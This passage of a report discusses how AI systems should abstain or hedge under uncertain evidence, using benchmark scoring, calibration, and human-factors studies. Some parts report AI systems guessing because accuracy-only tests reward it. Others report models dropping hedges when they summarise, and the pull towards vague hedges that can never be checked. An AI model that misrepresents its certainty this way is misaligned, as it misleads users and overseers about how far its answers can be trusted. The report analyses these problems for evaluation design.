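| 9 | −1,000 | 300 |

A scores higher on plain accuracy, by 80% to 57%, but B scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 1.35. Suppose A and B give the same answers to the 600 images that B accepts. A then gets 230 of the other 400 right and 170 wrong, so its extra answers are right 57.5% of the time. At a penalty of 1.35, the answer threshold is also 57.5%, so with any higher penalty A would do better to abstain on those 400 images too.

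The table deducts nothing for an abstention. If a person has to examine every image that B declines, B should lose points for each one. With a penalty of 3, the two systems tie when the deduction for an abstention is 0.7 points.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of AI models give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Nature* (2026) that this helps explain why language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. An earlier preprint of the argument, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), describes a model that was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

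A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When a test measures only accuracy, "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, and developers who choose between versions by test score will tend to keep the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues trace the false statements to an earlier stage of training, when a model learns to produce text like its training data. If nothing in that data distinguishes a true statement from a plausible false one, the model will produce some false ones. Later training could teach it to abstain in such cases, but the usual tests reward guessing.

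"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing how established tests are scored. Adding a separate hallucination test would do less, because developers have little reason to train a model to abstain if it gains on that test but loses points on ten well-known ones. The paper also proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. For example, the instructions might set a penalty of 3 points and tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

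*Reproducing the experiments*, the notes that accompany the code, describes a test of this on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Four leading models received all 4,326 questions, with different instructions about abstaining. The test also included a consistency check, which compares two answers from the same model to decide whether it should abstain. Without the check, the models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored.

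A negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, or more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. These are demanding standards for hard questions, but models could always abstain, so a model that could estimate its chances of being right and act on that estimate would not have scored below zero.

A consistency check catches wrong answers when they vary, as the three birthdays did. It also withholds some right answers, since a model that gets a question right 80% of the time will get it right twice in a row only about 64% of the time. It would help little at the cloudy site, where a system that ignores the hidden ground will probably answer "no launcher" both times.

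### Objections to penalties

Someone has to choose the penalty, and testers have no obvious right to decide for everyone else how bad a mistake is. But they can publish the score at several penalties and let the overseer choose. The overseer may not need an exact figure, because anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer B to A.

The objection that models may not follow a stated penalty is harder to answer. The negative scores on SimpleQA are evidence that they often don't. *Honesty Is a Race* also provides evidence, since a small model trained with penalties abstained far too little at some levels and too much at others. People also rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A developer can write one into the system's standing instructions and test its effect by running the same questions at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. If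 the answer rate hardly changes, the penalty has little effect, and software will have to apply the threshold instead.

Penalties can also make a useless system look good. A system that always abstains scores zero at every penalty, which puts it above A in the bottom row of the table. Testers should therefore report the answer rate next to the score.

### Current scores on a public test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a well-known test from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, already penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

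Scores have risen quickly. The best model in the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* soon reported a new high of 13. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44.

In October the company moved to a harder set of 3,000 questions. At the start of November, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) also gives 46 for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The published figures are enough to work out roughly what the same answers would have scored at other penalties, in points per 100 questions:

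| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

The order in the last column is the reverse of that in the first. Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, but it got about 22% wrong, compared with 2% for Argon. Argon passes Carbon at a penalty of about 4. Rounding in the published figures could move the scores in the last column by up to about 10 points, which might narrow the gap between Carbon and Argon but would not change the order. The models might have abstained more if their instructions had stated a penalty of 9.

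Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, including abstentions and partial answers. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. When these models failed to give the right answer, they usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining, but this doesn't mean that more than half of all their answers were wrong. With a hallucination rate of 59%, Astra would need to answer about 71% of the questions correctly to match Carbon's net score of 54.

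The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 22 out of 32, or 69%. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the rate becomes 22 out of 31, or 71%, although it has made no new mistakes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate, so the rise in this model's rate would cancel the gain from the extra right answer. It is safer to compare models by the share of their answers that are wrong, provided that the share of questions they answered is reported too.

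None of these scores shows how a model would treat a cloudy image. The questions test recall, with no image or document to read, and the answers are either right or wrong. An overseer needs a different score to judge whether "about 22%" was a good estimate.

### Scoring a hedged estimate

The usual score for a probability estimate is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the system puts the chance that a launcher is present at 22%, it scores 0.22², or about 0.05, if there is none and 0.78², or about 0.61, if there is one.

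One case says little, because a sound estimate of 22% will look bad about a fifth of the time. The average over many cases is more useful. Take 100 cloudy sites where the system saw nothing, 22 of which turn out to hold a launcher:

| Chance of a launcher reported at every site | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% ("no launcher") | 0.220 |
| 10% | 0.186 |
| 22% | 0.172 |
| 30% | 0.178 |
| 50% | 0.250 |

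The honest estimate gets the best score, which is why Damani and colleagues could build a training reward from the same formula. Even the best score here is not close to zero, because nobody can tell from these images which 22 sites hold a launcher. At clear sites where the system saw nothing, a correct estimate of 4% scores 0.038 on average. The difference comes from the cloud, so testers should not compare one system's score on cloudy images with another's on clear ones.

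An abstention has no probability to score, so one solution is to score the probability the reader would fall back on. At these sites that is the 30% from past reporting, which gives an abstention a score of 0.178. An estimate does better only if it lies between 14% and 30%, within 8 percentage points of the true rate. A system that reports 10% at the cloudy sites therefore does more harm than one that abstains, even though 10% sounds suitably uncertain. This method puts estimates and abstentions on a single scale, but only where readers have past reporting and would use it.

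### Calibration at each grade of evidence

Like an average error rate, good overall calibration can hide poor results under cloud. In the earlier example of 50 clear and 50 cloudy sites, suppose a system reports a 13% chance of a launcher at every site. Its estimates are calibrated overall because there are 13 launchers, 2 at the clear sites and 11 at the cloudy ones. But they are 9 percentage points too high at the clear sites and 9 points too low at the cloudy ones, where a commander most needs the warning.

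Testers should therefore sort the cases by evidence grade before comparing the estimates with the outcomes. Software or a person has to assign the grade, since a model that overlooks cloud would put cloudy images in the clear group.

Sorting leaves fewer cases in each group. If 11 of 50 cloudy sites have launchers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 35%, a range too wide to tell a good estimate from a poor one. To estimate a rate of about 22% to within 5 points, testers need roughly 260 sites in that group alone. If they can't get that many, they can use broader grades, such as "under half hidden" and "over half hidden", and report the uncertainty with the result.

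### Error against answer rate

Systems A and B may differ less than their totals suggest. A answers everything, but if it also gives confidence scores, an overseer could have it abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. To compare the systems fairly, testers lower each system's threshold step by step and record the error rate among the answers above the threshold. Plotting error rate against answer rate gives what researchers call a risk–coverage curve.

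On these curves, A has a 20% error rate when it answers every image, and B has a 5% error rate when it answers 60% of them. If 582 of A's 600 most confident answers are right, its error rate at a 60% answer rate is 3%, so A is the better system and only lacks a threshold for abstaining. If 540 are right, its error rate is 10%, and B is better at that answer rate. The totals of 800 and 570 correct answers are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which system is better.

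If a system's scores are unrelated to whether it is right, its curve of error rate against answer rate is flat, and abstaining more often doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable. When the scores are useful, the error rate falls as the system answers less often, as it did in Ortiz's video test.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, which averages the error over all answer rates. An overseer usually cares about only a small part of the curve. If staff can review only 200 of every 1,000 images, the system has to answer at least 800, so its error rate at an answer rate of 20% is irrelevant. Plotting a separate curve for each evidence grade shows whether a threshold that works on clear images still works on cloudy ones.

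### A test set for degraded evidence

These scores are only as reliable as the test cases. Testers learn the most by asking the same questions about the same sites at several levels of evidence quality, so that any change in the answers comes from the evidence. For the launcher system, they could collect clear images of sites where someone later confirmed what was there, then cover 30%, 60%, 90% and all of each image with artificial cloud.

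Testers must place the cloud without regard to where the launcher is. If they always cover the launcher and leave empty sites clear, a system can learn that cloud means a launcher. The share of sites with launchers should also match the 30% the system was told to expect. Test sets often contain equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and on such a set the estimates of a system that is well calibrated in real use would look too low.

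Some poor images have to be answerable. A launcher may stand in the only gap in the cloud, or the question may be about a hangar large enough to make out despite the blur. Without such cases, a system could get full marks by abstaining whenever an image looks bad. For the same reason, some sharp images should be unanswerable, such as a perfect picture of the wrong site. Testers can also reuse a clear image but date it three months earlier, which should move the estimate back towards the 30% from past reporting.

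Blank and missing images serve as controls. *Mirage* similarly recommends repeating image tests without the images. Varying the wording of the questions is also worthwhile. Artificial Analysis's Decision Index includes a test of whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are moved or reworded.

To decide which abstentions were justified, testers should label each case by what the evidence supports before they see any answers. Otherwise a lucky guess about hidden ground would count as proof that the question was answerable. Forensic scientists have a similar dispute over how to count inconclusive findings.

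With those labels, testers can calculate the recall and precision of abstention. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 images given to system B did not show enough to answer the question, and 225 of its 400 abstentions were on those images. Its recall is 90% (225 of 250). Its precision is 56% (225 of 400), because the other 175 abstentions were needless. Testers need both figures, since a system that abstained on everything would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 25%.

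What counts as a good result depends on the level. The next table assumes that the system spots 90% of launchers in view, has detected none, and faces a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer about the whole site.

| Version of the image | Correct chance of a launcher | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| No cloud | 4% | Answers "no launcher" |
| 30% cloud | 14% | Abstains on the whole site, gives the estimate and answers for the visible ground |
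| 60% cloud | 22% | The same, with a higher estimate |
| 90% cloud | 28% | The same, and adds that the image has barely changed the estimate |
| All cloud | 30% | Reports that the image shows no ground and that the figure comes from past reporting alone |
| No image | 30% | Reports that the image is missing and describes nothing |

If a launcher stands on ground free of cloud, the system should report the launcher at every level of cloud cover, including 90%. Its Brier score will get worse as cloud cover increases, but this is not a fault as long as its estimates still match the outcomes at each level. A system that reports 4% in every row of the table has learned to read clear images but not to account for cloud. One that reports 30% in every row is safe under full cloud but makes no use of clear images.

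## What overseers lose when the system gives a hedged estimate

A system could do well on every score in the last section and still mislead its users. Those scores evaluate the probability the system reported, not the one its readers understood. If someone shortens "unlikely (about 22%)" to "no launcher" before the report reaches the commander, the system's Brier score stays the same. Overseers therefore need to know how people pass on and interpret a hedged estimate after the system reports it.

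### Readers interpret the words differently

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

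Ordinary readers make similar mistakes in many languages. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues had 25 groups of people in 24 countries read sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, a university news site.

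If readers also interpret low probabilities as closer to 50% than they are, some will take precautions they don't need. At the clear site, the chance of a launcher is about 4%, which US analysts would call "almost no chance". A commander who reads that as 15% will put the expected loss from staying at 15, and will move the convoy if moving it means a loss of 10. The actual expected loss from staying is only 4.

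Printing numbers next to the words helps, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the IPCC's. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40% of people who could see the figures gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu suggested that some participants let their own views about the climate affect their answers. A commander who already believes that a site is empty might likewise interpret 22% as a lower probability.

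Another remedy is to change the definitions to fit how readers understand the terms. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to match its ranges to the public's reading of each term, and to print the range every time it uses one. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood word lists built this way better than the lists then used by the IPCC and by US and UK intelligence bodies. But if an AI system had its own definition of "unlikely", that definition would conflict with the official one in Directive 203, so an intelligence agency would do better to keep the official terms and always add the number.

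### Readers trust the answer despite the hedge

A model may compute useful information about its uncertainty that never reaches the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed members of the US public AI answers with the models' usual explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' computed confidence scores were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75–78% of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

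The researchers then had the models include "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" in their answers. People adjusted their trust accordingly, but they also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A page of fluent reasoning about the cloudy site could therefore lead an overseer to trust the estimate more than the hedge at the top warrants.

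When the wording matched the model's confidence score, people judged the model's reliability more accurately, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge can give a commander reason to doubt an answer, but the commander still needs another source to find a better one. Professional analysts may have such sources, so these results may understate how much a hedge helps them. The models tested were also much older than today's.

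Hedges can also make people reject correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI's wrong contributions when it didn't hedge and 34% when the researchers hedged exactly the wrong ones. No real system can place its hedges that well. When only 69% of the hedges were on errors, people accepted 41% of the hedged errors, down from 57%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. They accepted 49% of the hedged correct contributions, down from 87%.

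If 69 of 100 hedged answers are wrong and 31 are right, the hedges would lead people to reject about 11 more of the wrong answers and about 12 more of the right ones. Developers can improve this tradeoff by checking how often hedged answers are wrong and removing hedges that don't predict errors.

Training readers may help too. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments under uncertainty. It is unclear whether the training would also improve how they use an AI's estimates, but an overseer could easily test this.

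### The form of the hedge changes the decision

Critics of numerical probabilities worry that a number makes a guess look scientific and so encourages risky action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue. Some saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others saw numbers, such as 65%. They then used a seven-point scale to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

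Numbers made one group of 199 officials more cautious than words did. Their average support for the rescue was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words, while their support for waiting was 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 with words. In the other group, which read about three operations, numbers lowered support for acting by only 0.10, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger sample of online participants was also more cautious with numbers.

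The results contradict the critics but show a different problem for overseers. A developer who chooses whether the system says "likely" or "65%" may affect whether a rescue goes ahead, even though the evidence is the same. More caution isn't always better, because the hostages may be somewhere else by the time a second report arrives.

Using one format for every report at least keeps differences in wording from influencing some decisions and not others. Overseers can also show two versions of the same report to typical readers and compare their choices. These tests are limited because officials who rate a fictional rescue in a survey don't face real consequences.

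### The hedge disappears as the report moves upward

Three days after US intelligence agencies completed their secret estimate on Iraq in October 2002, the government published an unclassified version. The secret text said "we judge" that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active. The public text dropped those two words and stated the claim as fact. It also left out an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile.

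A senior intelligence officer told Senate investigators that avoiding "we" was a stylistic choice, because it was unclear whose name the paper would carry. The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. In Britain, Lord Butler's review found that the government's dossier on Iraqi weapons had omitted vital caveats about the limits of the intelligence, RFE/RL (2004) reported.

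AI models make the same kind of edit. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise medical notes for clinicians or rewrite them for patients. With ordinary instructions, the models kept the original certainty for only 34–46% of the findings they retained, and turned 38–45% into definite statements. "Possible pneumonia" might become "pneumonia". The table shows the outcome per 100 findings when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote summaries for clinicians.

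| What happened to the finding | Ordinary instructions | Told to preserve hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50 | 38 |
| Kept at the original level of certainty | 23 | 39 |
| Kept but stated as definite | 19 | 15 |

A few of the others became slightly more or less certain. The figures are rough, because the software that picked out the findings was about 82% accurate, and about a third of those findings were plain negatives such as "no pneumonia". But when the researchers asked the model directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level 78% of the time. As with the hidden furniture, a model that can detect uncertainty may still leave it out of its answer.

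The instruction to preserve hedges helped, but a general request for accuracy may not. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) directly compared AI and human summaries of research papers and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that chatbots prompted for accuracy were twice as likely to overgeneralise as those asked for a simple summary. A developer should therefore name the hedges to keep and check that the model kept them.

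In a small study, *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, at least in some fields. A launcher report should therefore state the likelihood and the hidden ground in its opening lines, in case the next model reads nothing else.

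Uncertainty can be lost even when no model writes a summary. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when one part of an AI system passes on its choice without its uncertainty. Suppose an image model gives a vehicle a 55% chance of being a launcher and a 30% chance of being a fuel tanker. It sends only "launcher" to a planning program, which then processes the label as certain. The Senate committee found a similar fault among human analysts, who built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward.

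In tests by Shi and colleagues, every model that received another model's uncertainty signal became less overconfident. They argue that a single score leaves out the reason for the doubt, and propose also passing on part of the sending model's internal state. A person can't read that state, so overseers would still need the gap record.

When AI models shorten a text, they are more likely to keep a hedge if it is in a labelled field. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims with the doubt in a field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor" and again with the same doubt in brackets. AI models then condensed each claim and seven other notes into 12 or 25 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30% of the labelled claims and 14% of the bracketed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% of the labelled claims and 41% of the bracketed ones. Making the bracketed note longer did not help.

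These limits were extremely tight, but they show that a label alone is not enough. It is safer to have software copy the field from the original report into the summary, without passing it through the summarising model. That works only while the report stays within the system, because the field is lost if an aide retypes the headline into a briefing.

Overseers can also audit the summaries. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for this, with questions such as whether a summary omits "may" or presents a tentative claim as certain. Another model answering these questions will probably catch a missing hedge more reliably than a change from "probable" to "possible", since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most trouble with those two levels.

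### Some hedges can never be wrong

An overseer can't check the statement "a launcher may be under the cloud" against the outcome, because it is true whether or not a launcher is there. Friedman and colleagues describe a concern that analysts prefer vague wording because they can reinterpret it later to deflect criticism, a practice known as "elastic redefinition". A developer has a similar incentive, because a system that always says "possible" never makes a visible mistake. Constant use of "moderate confidence", as apparently happens in the paper that ODNI released, gives an overseer just as little to check.

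Overseers can detect errors in numerical estimates by comparing them with outcomes. Suppose the system reports a 22% chance of a launcher at each of 40 sites, but the true rate is 40%. Overseers would expect about 9 launchers and find about 16, and a standard statistical test would have roughly a four in five chance of exposing the error. If the system had instead called a launcher "possible" at each site, no number of launchers found would contradict it.

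An overseer can check an estimate only if the system states the event, place and date along with the probability, and the overseer records what was later found. At sites that stay hidden, nobody may ever find out. A system can also hedge with numbers by repeating the 30% from past reporting everywhere, but the test set in the last section would reveal this.

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues had officials and online participants answer 35 questions about foreign policy, using either percentages or seven standard phrases. Those who gave percentages were more overconfident, especially the people who were worst at the task. They did not retreat towards 50% to avoid blame, as one might expect. Numbers make errors easier to find, but when people supply the numbers, such as the prior chance from past reporting, they may also add errors.

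### Weak leads can bury strong ones

A system that reports every small chance also creates work. Of the earlier 1,000 sites with 60% cloud, 300 hold a launcher. The system reports sightings at 143 sites, and 108 of them are real. The other 857 sites include 192 with launchers, so each still has about a 22% chance of holding one.

| System reports every site above | Leads | Launchers among the leads | False leads | Launchers not reported |
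|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| 50% | 143 | 108 | 35 | 192 |

If an analyst needs half an hour to check each lead, the 700 false ones take 350 hours. With the higher cutoff, the false leads take about 18 hours, but the system leaves out nearly two thirds of the launchers.

Sorting the leads by likelihood avoids much of this loss. Suppose the staff can check only 200 sites before the launchers move. If the list is in no particular order, they will find about 60 launchers. If they start with the most likely sites, they will check all 143 sightings and 57 of the other sites, and find about 121 launchers.

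The order is only as good as the estimates. In haze, a system that still gives its sightings a 76% chance of being real will send staff to too many empty sites. A crew that always parks under cloud also stays near the bottom of the list. Choosing the last 57 sites at random makes such crews more likely to be visited, and it lets overseers check whether the 22% figure is right.

### Whether hedging is always the safer choice

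A hedged estimate keeps information available only if the stated probability is calibrated and reaches the person who decides. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Developers may still see a hedge as the cautious option because it avoids both an outright error and an unhelpful silence.

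A calibrated estimate can still lose its hedge when it is summarized. In the best case Du and colleagues measured, 63% of the findings retained in summaries kept their original level of certainty. If two successive summaries each did that well and their errors were independent, only about 40% of the hedges would reach the final reader intact.

Hedging also has a downside when the evidence is good. "No launcher" is correct about 96% of the time at a clear site. If the system opens with "I'm not sure", a commander may discount the answer and move a convoy unnecessarily. Reporting a 4% chance of a launcher is just as honest and less likely to cause that mistake.

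Overseers can test what gets lost by sending 100 reports with known likelihoods through the usual summaries and briefings, then asking the last reader of each one how likely a launcher is and what they would do. If many readers answer "there isn't one" when the original estimate was 22%, improving the model's calibration won't help until someone fixes the summaries and briefings. Readers who know about the test may pay closer attention than usual, so the real losses could be larger.

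## What overseers lose when the system abstains

When the system abstains, the overseer loses whatever the system had worked out about the site. However, there is also no estimate for anyone to misread or strip of its hedge before it reaches the commander. How much the loss matters depends largely on how readers interpret the abstention and on whether anyone later checks the cases the system declined.

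### Weak signs that never reach the reader

Suppose three systems examine the launcher site separately, using a hazy photograph, a radar image and a batch of reports. Each finds a sign, such as a long shape in the haze, that is twice as likely at a site with a launcher as at one without. Based on past reporting, the chance of a launcher was 30%. One sign raises it to 46%, two to 63% and all three to 77%.

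If each system answers only when it is at least 75% sure, all three abstain. The commander still has only the 30% chance of a launcher estimated from past reporting. A commander who would lose 50 by moving the convoy will therefore leave it in place, although the expected loss from staying is now 77. Forcing the systems to answer would not help, because each puts the chance of a launcher at 46% and would answer "no launcher".

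The remedy is for each system to pass on the sign it found and the sign's strength, even when it abstains in its own report, so that a person or program can combine the signs from all the systems. The 77% assumes that the signs are independent, which they would not be if the same fuel truck caused all three.

### Silence that looks like "nothing there"

A map that marks only the launchers a system has found is blank both where the system searched and found nothing and where it abstained. Eye screening shows how many cases can be missed when abstentions look like negative results. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI systems that screen for it, using photographs from a German diabetes centre. Eye specialists also examined all 1,716 patients.

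One system, IDx-DR, gave no result for 571 patients. It rejected the images of 438 as too poor, and the other 133 had no images or too few. The published detection rates imply that 130 of the 571, or 23%, had more than mild disease, compared with 16% of the patients who got a result. Anyone who took "no result" to mean "healthy" would have missed those 130, whereas IDx-DR missed only 18 among the patients it gave a result.

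An unreadable image can be a sign of disease. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders could not grade 50 eyes, and 21 of those had cataracts, which cloud the lens. A report marked only "ungradable" leaves out a possible reason to see a doctor.

### The eye-screening trial in Thailand

Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take ten weeks. A Google AI system could in principle return them in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied its use at 11 Thai clinics by watching and interviewing the nurses.

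Google had designed the system to reject images below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives rejection rates of 8% to 39% in Thailand.

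The quality threshold protected the system's accuracy, but a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no disease, and they sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit it.

The researchers changed the rules during the study so that a rejected image no longer meant automatic referral. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records. This saved some patients a journey but used the time of specialists who were already scarce.

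In a later deployment in India, staff try to improve the evidence first. They take up to three photographs of each eye. If none is good enough, they widen the pupil with drops and try again, and they refer the patient only if that fails too. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 images from this programme. The system rejected 947 of them (20.9%) and specialists rejected 596 (13.1%), so the specialists could read at least 351 of the images the system rejected. The developers had set the threshold to favour accurate diagnoses, and a hospital could in principle choose a different one.

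Small differences in this threshold will affect many people. In *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*, Google's director for Thailand, หวาง (2025), announced support for about a million screenings there over ten years. If a fifth ended without a result, 200,000 people would need some other check.

The German study suggests that a score from a poor image can still be useful. The second system, RetCAD, flagged the images of 120 patients as poor but scored them anyway. The table applies if a clinic refers everyone who has a positive result or no result.

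| System | Patients referred | Missed patients with more than mild disease | Of those, severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 18 | 2 |
| RetCAD, manufacturer's threshold | 369 | 80 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 766 | 15 | 2 |

With the lower threshold, RetCAD missed about as many patients as IDx-DR and needed 134 fewer referrals. Poschkamp and colleagues chose that threshold using the same patients, so it would probably do less well with other patients. The two systems also differ in other ways besides how they handle poor images.

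Referring a case to a person doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a Thai study of 7,651 patients in which specialists checked every image as a precaution. The AI caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, and the specialists caught 84.8%. Specialists may still do better on the images an AI rejects, but an overseer would have to measure that.

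### How people decide after an abstention

Designers often assume that people will treat a case the AI declined as if no AI had been involved. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this on 198 people, who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 images on which the AI had abstained, chosen so that the AI's own guess was right for exactly half.

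| What people saw with the image | Share of images they judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| That the AI had abstained | 61.9% |
| The AI's guess | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages in the paper. People did best when they knew the AI had abstained but did not know its guess. Bondi and colleagues think people may have taken the message as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder.

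Wrong guesses lowered people's accuracy more than right guesses raised it. On images where the AI was wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% in the other conditions. On images where the AI was right, seeing its guess raised accuracy by about 5 points. People and the AI tended to find the same images difficult, so people were often unsure when they saw a wrong guess.

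A newer study of clinicians found that abstaining can also cause harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI gave separate scores for the common causes, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together. Some clinicians saw all the scores. For others, the system withheld the wrong scores and a few right ones, with a message that it "defers to you".

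The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold its score.

| | No AI | AI's score shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but not the extra missed treatments. Out of 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 42 after an abstention and 31 when they worked without AI. In this setting, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

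Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the abstention as "no diagnosis", although all had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The causes the AI did score may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the groups also differed in age and training. The study used online cases, and everyone did the cases without AI first, so the order may have affected the results.

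The results differ partly because the tasks do. The wildlife test asked only one question about each image, so when the AI abstained, it gave no other answers about that image. The clinicians saw answers to some questions and blanks for others, as a commander might in a report on launchers, fuel trucks and radar vehicles. Developers could print "launcher: not assessed, 30% from past reporting" in the same type as the answers. Neither study tested such wording, so overseers would need to test it with their own staff.

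### Groups that get fewer or worse answers

Abstaining can improve a system's average accuracy while making it less fair. Suppose a launcher system covers 800 desert sites and 200 forest sites.

| | Right at desert sites | Right at forest sites | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at every site | 720 of 800 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 86% |
| Abstains when its confidence is low | 679 of 700 (97%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 93% |

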